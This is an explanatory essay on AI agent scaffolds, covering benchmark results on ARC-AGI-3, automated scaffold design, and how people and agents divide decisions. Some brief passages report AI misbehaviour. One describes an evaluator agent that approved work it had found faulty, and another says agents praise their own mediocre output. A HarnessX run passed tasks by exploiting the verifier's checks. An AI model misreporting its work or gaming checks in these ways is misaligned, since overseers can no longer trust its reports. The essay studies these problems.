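OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction instead of dropping old turns. It uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games, where Sol's official score was 7.8%.

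OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher figure. ARC Prize, however, ran the next comparison itself, on the semi-private games. Its Standard scaffold, like the earlier one, gives every model the same simple interface and leaves it to write down what it wants to remember. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

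| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The gain in the last row is puzzling, because a model with its reasoning switched off should have little private reasoning to keep. Compaction or some other difference between the two scaffolds probably accounts for much of it.

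Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate the causes by changing one feature at a time. The model was Gemini 3.8 Flash, playing four public games:

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | Discarded | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | Discarded | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | Discarded | 36.3 |
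| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Kept | 71.8 |

Summaries and notes in plain text recovered 86% of the difference between the two official scaffolds, so most of the benefit may not require any company's special features. The exact shares are very uncertain. Each score comes from one run per game, and two runs of one game with the Standard scaffold scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also chose games where the difference was already known to be large.

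A simpler experiment shows more clearly when losing earlier history matters. GPT-6 Luna needed a fact from much earlier in a task, which the scaffold had since dropped from the history. The model succeeded in all 200 runs when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it could not, about the same as guessing. A coding agent can usually reopen a file that is no longer in its history. In ARC-AGI-3, however, a rule that the model inferred 50 moves ago does not appear on the screen, so the model may have to work it out again if the scaffold drops it.

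### The designers' solution or the model's own work

The Human Intelligence Harness and the Provider Adapter both produce scores above 95%, but for very different reasons. People put their knowledge of the games into the Human Intelligence Harness, whereas the Provider Adapter contains no information about any game. It keeps the model's own record and conclusions, including any misunderstanding of the rules.

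Many scaffolds on the community leaderboard fall between these extremes. Retrodict, which reports 99.9% on the public games, requires the model to check any proposed rule against the recorded history before making moves based on it. In Tycho, which reports 100%, the model can have a builder write a working simulation of the game, test it and use it for planning. Neither method requires anyone to know a particular game's solution, but both include people's ideas about how to investigate an unfamiliar game, which is part of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test.

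A capable model can also come up with such methods itself. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold from the Duke team that let it run code, the model decided what tools to build for each game and wrote them itself. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols.

### Which comparison is fair?

ARC Prize defends the Standard scaffold because it gives every company's model the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. Astra was good at this and developed a shorthand for objects, rules and plans.

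OpenAI objects that identical conditions can still favour some models over others. It trains its models to reason privately and to continue from that reasoning, so a scaffold that discards that reasoning tests them in a way that users of ChatGPT or Codex never experience. The comparison with people supports OpenAI on this point, because ARC Prize's human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, though they had no notepad or code interpreter. By the same standard, PRO-LONG gives a model more help than the testers had.

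Chollet largely accepted the argument in July. Scaffolds made for the benchmark were still not allowed, but he accepted general settings if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer could use them. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies made comparisons less equal, and wanted the settings and costs reported clearly. The current policy allows both the Standard and the Provider Adapter, with separate, labelled results.

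Labelling each score with its scaffold matters because comparing scores across scaffolds can exaggerate progress. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different scaffolds. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did this, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison. The overview table in ARC Prize's *Results* still makes this mistake easy, because it lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column without naming the scaffold. By November the table also listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at above 97%, which leaves little room to distinguish between the best ones.

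### Does the gain survive on new tasks?

Researchers can estimate how much of a scaffold's benefit comes from its designers' knowledge of particular tasks by comparing how much it raises scores on the tasks the designers worked with and on tasks they never saw. If most of the gain disappears on the unseen tasks, the scaffold probably contained solutions or adjustments that fitted only the original ones.

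Lehmann and Vahdati applied this test to scaffolds that models had built for themselves. Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort each produced three scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 and revised them twice, using the records of five games. The researchers then compared scores on those five games with scores on 20 others that had not been used in the revisions. Before the revisions, the average scores on the two groups were nearly the same (26.1 and 24.5).

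| Change | Gain on tasks used for design | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two revisions by the model (Lehmann and Vahdati) | +8.4 points | +2.8 points |
| Provider Adapter instead of Standard, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | No such tasks | +35.9 points |

Only a third of the gain from the revisions carried over to new games, and the uncertainty is large enough that the true average gain there could be zero. The Provider Adapter does far better on this test. OpenAI uses the adapter's two main features in general products, and the gain appeared on games that remain secret.

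Scaffolds designed for a benchmark can help other models and carry over to new tasks to some degree. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a scaffold that a program had automatically improved for GPT-5.4. When the researchers gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 without further changes, the score rose by 8 points on the tasks used for the improvement and by 3.4 on new ones. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), however, none of the scaffold methods produced a measurable gain on new puzzles. In one case, a GLM model had solved 98% of the practice puzzles and filled the scaffold with programs and notes, but a Qwen model could not use them on new puzzles built from the same basic operations.

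ARC Prize's competition applies a similar test by ranking entries on hidden games. The winner of the first interim prize, Tufa Labs, kept its scaffold simple and found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance, according to ARC Prize (2026). The third-placed entrant built a system to generate and compare several possible moves, but scored best with it switched off. The same entrant found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the ranking.

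Tycho's 100% score doesn't establish how well the scaffold transfers to new games, because its builders used the whole public set when choosing how it should play. Opus 5, the model Tycho used, averaged 40% on 20 of those games when it played with scaffolds it had built and revised itself. The difference may come partly from better general design and partly from choices that suit these particular games. A run on the semi-private set would help separate the two.

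A scaffold that passes still contains human judgement. People decided that a model should keep its reasoning and summarise old turns, and those decisions proved useful well beyond one set of tasks. How well they transfer depends on how different the new tasks are. A strategy for exploring coloured grids might work on every hidden ARC game but be useless for checking a company's accounts, so a firm that wants an accounting agent should test it on accounts the designers never saw.

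The tasks also have to be new to the model. ARC Prize believes that leading models were trained on large amounts of material resembling the two earlier versions of its benchmark. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. That advantage was in the model's weights, so removing the scaffold would not have removed it.

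## Do better models make scaffolding unnecessary?

Training can also give models abilities that the scaffold used to supply. In 2022, ReAct had to show PaLM worked examples to make it alternate between thoughts and actions. Today's models do this without examples because they learned it in training. Some engineers expect training to replace most of the scaffold. Others expect people to use better models for harder tasks, which will need new scaffolds.

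### The case for relying on the model

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, expects better models to replace today's scaffolds and routers, the programs that decide which model should answer a question. He bases this on what happened with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Before they existed, engineers built systems that called GPT-4o many times to get it to reason through a problem. Then OpenAI trained models that reasoned by themselves. Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) quotes Brown on the older method: "in many ways, it makes it worse".

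Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, called it "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model". He said his team rewrote it every three or four weeks and that it became simpler. Even so, the code that leaked in 2026 had thousands of lines, but McAteer reports that Anthropic recently deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives.

The general argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton looked back on 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Building human knowledge into a system improves it quickly, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it eventually do better.

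*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, a blog post about scaffolds, applies this to a research assistant built by the engineer Lance Martin. In 2024 his program had a model divide a question into sections, research and write the sections in parallel calls, and then joined the results. It avoided tool calls because models handled them unreliably. When models improved, Martin switched to agents with tools but still had the sections written in parallel, and they did not fit together. The reports got better once he moved all the writing to one final step.

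Sutton's argument applies most directly to scaffolds that prescribe how a model should do a task. He recommended search as well as learning, so his argument does not count against a scaffold that uses computation to search by running many attempts and keeping the best one.

### The case for the scaffold

Jerry Liu, who heads the software company LlamaIndex, thinks the main limit on the value users get from AI is their ability to design the model's context and workflow. Harrison Chase, a cofounder of LangChain, makes a similar argument about long-running agents in Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*. Larger context windows have not solved the problem. *Fragments* (2026), notes from a retreat for software developers, explains that a model may still focus on the wrong part of a long context. One participant kept the file of project rules below 200 lines for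 this reason.

A more ambitious claim is that better models create new uses for scaffolds. The November repeat of the Fermat proof fits this view. The agents no longer needed Prove2Me, but running 1,000 of them at once required separate sandboxes and new monitoring.

Both sides have something to sell, as Latent Space points out. Brown's employer sells models, while Liu and Chase sell tools for building scaffolds. Latent Space was also advertising a conference with sessions on harness engineering. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell both models and agents, so they have a commercial interest in both sides. Cherny played down the importance of the scaffold in his own product, which also attracts customers to Anthropic's models.

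To find out whether part of a scaffold has become unnecessary, someone has to remove it and see how a newer model does without it. Supporters of the model-centred view cite two tests that instead compare complete scaffolds at one point in time. METR found that Claude Code and Codex did not clearly beat simpler scaffolds. In the other test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.5 points higher in Claude Code than in SWE-agent, while GPT-5.2 did better in SWE-agent.

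### Anthropic's three-agent experiment

In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described doing this with successive Claude models. The original scaffold was for Sonnet 4.5. The user wrote a detailed specification, one agent turned it into a list of tasks, and another built the features one by one. Context resets between sessions kept Sonnet from finishing too early.

The engineer also wanted to fix agents' tendency to praise their own work, even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. He had one agent (the generator) do the work and another (the evaluator) judge it, and tried this first on web design. He wrote four criteria (coherence, originality, technical craft and usability) and gave the first two more weight because Claude already did well on the others. In each of 5 to 15 rounds, the evaluator used the page in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique, and the generator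 then revised the page.

The first nine rounds produced a polished but predictable page for a Dutch art museum. In the tenth, the generator started over and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. Later versions were generally better, but the engineer sometimes preferred one from the middle of a run.

He then built a scaffold for complete applications with three agents:

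- The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
- The generator builds the application in stages called sprints, one feature at a time.
- The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and grades it. If any grade is too low, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what the finished feature had to do. The third sprint of one project had 27 such requirements.

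The engineer used Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, once with a single agent and once with all three. The three-agent version cost over 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games did not respond to input. The three agents planned 16 features over ten sprints, and their program produced a playable game, though it still had faults, such as a wall too high to jump over.

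A working game is clearly better than a broken one, but this was a single request, and the person judging the results had designed the scaffold. With the scaffold's larger budget, a single agent could have made 20 attempts or spent much longer on repairs, so the comparison does not show how much the three roles contributed beyond the extra spending.

The evaluator could replace the engineer in each sprint only because he had first written his standards into its instructions. In early runs it found real faults, then decided they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and changed its instructions to correct them. After several rounds its grading seemed reasonable to him, though it still missed some bugs in features that were harder to reach.

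He then tried to simplify the scaffold. At first he removed so much at once that the results got worse and he could not tell which parts had mattered. After that he removed one part at a time. Opus 4.6 was released during this work, which gave him further reason to simplify.

| Part | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Needed | Dropped | Not used |
| Building in separate stages | One feature at a time | Sprints | Dropped |
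| Planner | None, user wrote the specification | Added | Kept |
| Evaluator | None | After every sprint | After the whole build |

With Opus 4.6, he asked for a program for recording and mixing music. The generator worked coherently for over two hours without sprints, and the whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found important gaps. For example, users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button did not record. The planner was also still useful, because without it the generator built a simpler application.

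The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth paying for when a task is at the limit of what the model can do reliably, and a waste of money on easier tasks. As models improve, that limit moves, so a company may stop paying for an evaluator on one project and need it on a more ambitious one. In his view, better models change which scaffolds are useful but don't narrow the range.

The experiment supports both sides. Two parts of the scaffolding became unnecessary within a few model releases, as Brown would expect, while two others were added and stayed useful. But the engineer judged a few applications by inspection instead of measuring performance on a benchmark. The case for dropping resets is stronger than the case for dropping sprints, because he had observed the behaviour that resets were meant to correct and seen it largely disappear.

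### Training a model inside its scaffold

A model can take over work from its scaffold through reinforcement learning. During training, it attempts a task inside the scaffold, a verifier scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model also learns to work with the scaffold's tools and message formats. In *How I think about Codex* (Chua, 2026), an OpenAI engineer confirms that the company trains its Codex models with the Codex scaffold present. The models learn to use its tools, check their work and continue after compaction.

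OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows through compaction". The training may work by rewarding the model at the end of a long task. If a summary leaves out an important fact and the task fails, the model becomes less likely to write that kind of summary, and so it learns what to keep. Software outside the model still has to start the compaction and replace the old history. A model of fixed depth also probably cannot reproduce every search procedure in a single pass, which would put a formal limit on how much scaffolding it can replace.

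*HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) describes a system that improves a model and its scaffold together. It groups attempts at the same task, including attempts made with different versions of the scaffold, and gives each one a score:

```
score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose a model tries to answer a question four times. Two attempts with an old scaffold fail, and two with a new scaffold that has a tool for opening web pages succeed. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training makes the model's successful choices more likely, including its use of the new tool. The system also uses these attempts as evidence for improving the scaffold, so it does not need extra runs to train the model.

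Training the small model Qwen3.5-9B together with its scaffold gave a best score of 41.7% on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, compared with 37.4% from improving the scaffold alone. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, joint training gave a best score of 54%, compared with 49% for the scaffold alone. Both results were measured on the tasks used for training. The experiment did not include training the model inside a fixed scaffold, so it does not show that joint training is better than training the model alone.

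A model trained inside one scaffold can become dependent on it. According to *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, a model that moves to another scaffold has to work with unfamiliar tool descriptions, a different loop and differently arranged context. This makes it harder for customers to combine one company's model with another company's scaffold. A training scaffold that does too much can also limit what a model learns. For example, if the scaffold automatically retries every failed tool call, the model never learns to recover from an error.

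The model maker's scaffold is not always the best one, however. The same post cites a benchmark on which Opus 4.5 scored 59.1% in Letta Code, a scaffold designed around long-term memory, and 41.6% in Claude Code. The benchmark rewarded memory, so the result may not carry over to other work. But it shows that a scaffold's useful extra ability can outweigh the model's familiarity with another scaffold.

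### Letting models design scaffolds

Models can also write and revise scaffolds while their own weights stay the same. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the designer is Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The search works as follows:

1. People supply a few existing scaffolds, a set of search tasks and a program that scores the answers.
2. The system runs each scaffold on the search tasks and saves its code, its scores and a full record of every run in a folder.
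3. The designer looks through the folder with ordinary search commands, works out why earlier scaffolds failed, and writes one or more new ones.
4. A program checks that each new scaffold runs correctly, tests it on the search tasks and adds the results to the folder.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, typically about 20.
6. The system tests the best scaffolds on tasks that the designer has never seen. If cost matters too, it keeps every scaffold that no other beats on both accuracy and the amount of text it uses.

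The designer built much better scaffolds when it had the complete records. On a text classification problem, the best scaffold scored 56.7% on the search tasks when the designer could read the complete records, 41.3% when it saw only code and scores, and 38.7% when it also got model-written summaries. The summaries probably left out the details needed to trace a failure to its cause.

On new examples from the same three datasets, the final scaffold scored 48.6%, while the best one designed by people scored 40.9% and used over four times as much context. Most of the gain came from one dataset, in which the model predicted criminal charges from case descriptions. In another test, the designer wrote a scaffold that finds similar solved problems for a model working on Olympiad mathematics. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used to develop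 it. A standard search method achieved all but 1.3 points of that gain.

*HarnessX* uses a more elaborate process, with separate stages for summarising failures, planning changes, writing them and criticising them. A fixed rule then rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. The system raised scores for 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average gain of 14.5 points across all 15. These figures use the best score from each run, again on the tasks used for the search. When the researchers replaced the four stages with a single agent, the score on GAIA fell only from 87.4% to 86.4%, well within the margin of error. With a capable model, dividing the work into stages had little effect on accuracy, though it used about 12% fewer tokens.

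*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models with human scaffold designers. Nine models each had to improve a scaffold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They could test their changes on 160 tasks, and the final scores came from 448 others.

| Scaffold | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Revised by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
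| Revised by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Designed by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came close to the human designs overall and beat them on general tasks. Search tasks carry two fifths of the weight in the overall score and account for about 13 of its 16.6 points of improvement. The starting scaffold had only a command line and a way to submit an answer, so much of the model's success came from adding obviously missing tools for searching the web and reading pages. It gained little on office work, where a good scaffold needs specialised procedures.

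Each model had only one full run. The GPT-5.6 Sol run cost over $500, while GLM-5.2 reached 43.5 for under $40. The researchers also selected tasks that respond to changes in the scaffold, so the gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks.

### More reliable or more capable?

Searching for a better scaffold involves running an agent many times, so a fair comparison gives an agent with the original scaffold the same number of attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a different automated search method from Meta-Harness. When tests were used to identify successful attempts, five attempts with the original scaffold solved 82.0% of the tasks, compared with 79.0% for five attempts with successive redesigns. On tasks not used in the search, the original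 and redesigned scaffolds both averaged 63.2%.

The results were much better on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 when it kept refining its play in a fixed scaffold, and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its notes, tools and instructions during a game. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The models adapted their scaffolds to each game, so these results don't show that they can design one that works for games in general. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method suits these games because they are unfamiliar, leave plenty of room for improvement and give detailed feedback.

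A higher score can mean that an agent solves new tasks or that it succeeds more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving agents up to 128 attempts per task and counting the tasks they solved at least once. For example, a scaffold that raises the chance of success on a task from 5% to 50% makes a large difference when the agent gets one attempt. But with 64 attempts, the original agent would already have a 96% chance of solving the task at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁴).

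One experiment compared GPT-OSS-20B, in a scaffold improved with Meta-Harness, with GPT-OSS-120B, which has about six times as many parameters, in the original scaffold. On the criminal charges dataset, the smaller model led by 16 points with one attempt per case. With 64 attempts, it solved 56 of the 100 cases and the larger model solved 60. The smaller model solved seven cases that it could not solve in the original scaffold, but failed four that it had solved there. The new scaffold therefore mostly helped it succeed more often on cases it could already solve.

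A scaffold can make new tasks solvable when it changes which information the model finds. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold ran nearly the same search twice and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for a name from the first result. It found the article in 125 of its attempts and answered correctly in 122.

But on the hardest questions and tasks, no improved scaffold beat a larger model or the same model with more reasoning effort. This supports Brown's view for problems where the reasoning itself is difficult. The stronger system also used a scaffold, however, so the result does not show that it could have managed without one.

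Automated designs can contain hidden assumptions, as human ones can. One improved scaffold chose its instructions partly by counting the possible labels. It allowed several answers for legal cases because a defendant can face several charges. It then applied the same rule to messages from a bank's customers and gave two labels where only one could be correct. Such a mistake is at least visible in the code. In a HarnessX run, a change raised the score from 74.8% to 79.6%, but some of the newly solved tasks passed only because the answers exploited patterns in the verifier's checks. The system detected this two rounds later and restricted the tool responsible.

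In all these systems, people still choose the test tasks and decide what the verifier rewards, how much the search may spend and which files the designer may change. If a shop rewarded its agent for closing complaints quickly, an automated search might find a scaffold that turns customers away. The search would have worked as specified, and someone at the shop would have to realise that the objective was wrong.

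### Which parts fade and which remain

Some parts of a scaffold make up for a weakness in the model. Others provide things that better reasoning cannot, such as access to information, a record of what happened, or permission to act.

| Part | What it provides | Effect of better models |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets, sprints, prompts to reason step by step | Help with a weakness | Often become unnecessary |
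| Compaction | Help with deciding what to keep, and software to replace the history | Summaries improve, but the software remains |
| Evaluator | Criticism, and observations of the running product | Criticism is needed less often, but someone or something still has to run the product |
| Web search, command line, database connection | Access | Special tools get simpler, but the connection remains |
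| Session log, version history | Records | Remain |
| Permission rules, spending limits, credentials | Authority | Remain, and may matter more |

The browser agent in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* shows that the scaffolding that gives a model access can get simpler and still be necessary. The agent's scaffold has only about 600 lines. When the scaffold lacked a function for uploading files, the model wrote one. The model could do this only because the scaffold already connected it to a browser.

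Anthropic tried to separate the lasting parts of its hosted agent service from the temporary ones. The interfaces for the session log and the sandbox are fixed, while the loop and the methods for managing context can change with each model. Anthropic compares the fixed interfaces to an operating system's basic commands, which work the same way on a 1970s disk and a modern drive. A log stored outside the agent is also useful for checking what the agent did, because even an excellent account by a more capable model of its own work would not be independent evidence.

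Better models can also make a restriction more important. Anthropic considered protecting credentials by giving each one narrow permissions, but this assumes that the model cannot do much harm with a limited credential. That assumption becomes less safe as models improve, so the company moved the credentials out of the sandbox.

Training can build a skill into a model's weights, but it can't give the model authority. A model may learn to predict which refunds a manager would approve, but predicting an approval doesn't authorize the refund. As McAteer puts it, "A model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions." Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI safety researcher, similarly writes that even if models take over many improvements from scaffolds, "the need to specify goals and context will not disappear" (NeuronFeed's *Lilian Weng maps harness engineering as path to AI self improvement*).

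Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a model. Alex Zhang, first author of *Recursive Language Models*, argues in *Language Models will be Scaffolds* that a language model is anything that turns text into text, so a neural network with software around it can qualify. The definition matters in practice because AI companies increasingly run compaction and other parts of the scaffold on their own servers. Customers then maintain less code and may think the model has absorbed the scaffold, although the AI company is still running that software.

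Removing one part at a time, as Anthropic's engineer did, works well for finding out whether a model still needs a planner, but poorly for deciding whether an agent still needs a spending limit. The limit has no effect on runs in which the agent stays below it, so removing it might not change any test score.

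## Which decisions do people still make when agents do the work?

When someone sets a spending limit for an agent, that one decision applies to thousands of steps the agent takes alone. People who work with agents make many decisions like this. They are easy to miss if we only ask whether a person took part in the work, so it helps to specify who does what.

### Two ways to describe the division of labour

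In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. They use a ten-level scale to describe how far choices are automated. At level 1 the person decides without help from the computer. At level 5 the computer suggests an option and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

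In the online shop that charged customers twice, an agent could search the payment logs, identify the 41 customers, propose refunds and send the money once a developer approved. The agent would do nearly all the gathering, analysis and execution, but the decision would stay at level 5. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend automating decisions less than the other functions when mistakes have serious consequences. People who no longer make the decisions tend to lose track of what is happening and lose the skill they would need to take over.

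In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade the whole agent by the role left to its user.

| Level | User's role | In the repair of the double charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer directs the work and asks the agent for single steps, such as a search |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and write code, and the developer can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks whether customers often buy the same thing twice |
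| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the developer only when it is stuck or a step is risky, such as a refund |
| 5 | Observer | The developer can read the logs and stop the agent, but the agent never asks |

Autonomy can be treated as a design choice separate from capability. A company can put a very capable model in a scaffold that requires a person's approval before every step, or let a weak one run unattended.

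Both frameworks start from a task that somebody has already set, but tasks vary in how much they leave open. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* illustrates this with the stages of an employee's career. A new engineer is told to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one is asked to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. An agent can therefore work at level 5 on the export button while people still make every decision about what to build next quarter.

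### A product without hand-written code

OpenAI's software experiment, described by Lopopolo, is an example of such a mixture. In late August 2025, a team started with an empty code repository and a rule that nobody would write code by hand. Five months later, Codex had produced about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 changes. The team grew from three engineers to seven, and hundreds of people at OpenAI used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

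Progress was slow at first because the agent, Codex, lacked tools and a clear structure to work in. The engineers broke large goals into smaller parts and described each part in a prompt. When Codex failed, they asked what capability was missing and had Codex build it. For instance, they let it start its own copy of the application, operate it through a browser and query its logs. An engineer could then ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex could measure whether it had succeeded. A person still had to decide whether start-up time mattered and how short it should be.

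People could review changes but did not have to. Codex checked its own work, requested reviews from other agents and revised each change until those agents approved it. A million lines in 1,500 changes averages almost 700 lines per change, and the team merged 3.5 changes per engineer per day. Engineers could hardly have read everything, since each would have had over 2,300 lines to read a day, not counting code that later changes replaced.

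The team instead wrote down its standards. A file of about 100 lines told the agent where to find design documents, plans and quality grades. Automatic checks enforced naming conventions, file size limits, and rules about which parts of the program could depend on which others. In a talk about the project, Lopopolo gives the example of a rule that every network request must have a time limit and a way to retry. Once somebody has written such a rule, reviewers no longer have to look for requests that lack them.

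The engineers set some standards after repeatedly having to clean up code written by Codex, which copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones. They used to spend every Friday correcting the results. They then wrote down a set of principles and had agents search regularly for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute. The engineers also decided to accept code that does not match their own stylistic preferences if it is correct and later agents can work with it.

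Engineers often only observed individual changes, but people still set the priorities and acceptance criteria for the product as a whole. Codex was also supposed to ask a person when a change required judgement, although it had to recognise those cases itself.

Lopopolo acknowledges that the team does not know whether a program written entirely by agents will keep a coherent design over several years, or where human judgement adds the most. The team also merged changes with few required checks, reasoning that mistakes were easy to correct and waiting would slow the work. That is plausible for an internal test product but much less so for software that moves customers' money. Böckeler adds that nearly all the measures concern the internal quality of the code, and that the post contains little about how the team verified that the product did what users needed. She also notes that OpenAI has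 an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The time saving is the team's own estimate, and no second team built the same product by hand for comparison.

### How much research do agents lead?

Agents also lead some of the research inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. The share was 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

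"Led" is a level on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It ranks above collaborating with people and below working fully autonomously, so a person still supervises work that Claude leads. KSL also reports that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research work and that none of the measured work was fully autonomous. Since 26% and 90% add up to more than 100%, the collaborative share must include at least some of the work that Claude led.

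Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If they tend to overstate a model's contribution, the 26% is too high. The increase since March is more reliable, provided Anthropic used the same rater and instructions throughout. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access its own risk assessment teams have.

An agent can do most of the work without making the most important decisions. Suppose a researcher spends ten minutes choosing between two experiments, and an agent then spends 50 hours building and running the chosen one. The agent did 99.7% of the work, measured in hours. But if the other experiment would have been far more useful, the researcher's choice affected the value of the project more than anything the agent did.

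Other evidence suggests that people still make most of the large decisions. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Fortune (2026) adds that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers handed over very little high-level planning. These figures also come from OpenAI itself, which has reason to emphasise that people remain in charge.

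The pattern is similar among customers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the person knew the subject well. This may be because an expert can describe a large task precisely enough to hand over all of it, while a beginner has to discover the requirements along the way.

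Choosing what to do next may also be shifting to the models. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, and its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the score as the share of cases in which Claude matched the researcher's judgement, but also says the aim was to find out whether Claude could choose a *better* step. If 64% is the rate of agreement, Claude still chose differently from the researcher in over a third of the cases, for better or worse. If it is the share of cases in which Claude's step was better, Claude already chose better than the researcher in most of the cases tested.

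### What people contributed to two mathematical results

In mathematics, choosing a problem is often easier to separate from searching for a solution, because the problem has a precise statement. In two results from autumn 2026, people did very little of the searching.

On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The problem is to find the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, such as 500 towns to be linked by cable, given the price of every possible link. In 1995, Karger, Klein and Tarjan found a method whose expected running time grows in proportion to the number of links, but it relied on random choices. Until the new paper, nobody knew whether an algorithm could be as fast without them.

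In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers, who credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result. They still had to judge whether the argument was correct, which steps were unnecessary and what a reader would need explained. But a few years earlier, finding the main idea would have been the larger part of the achievement.

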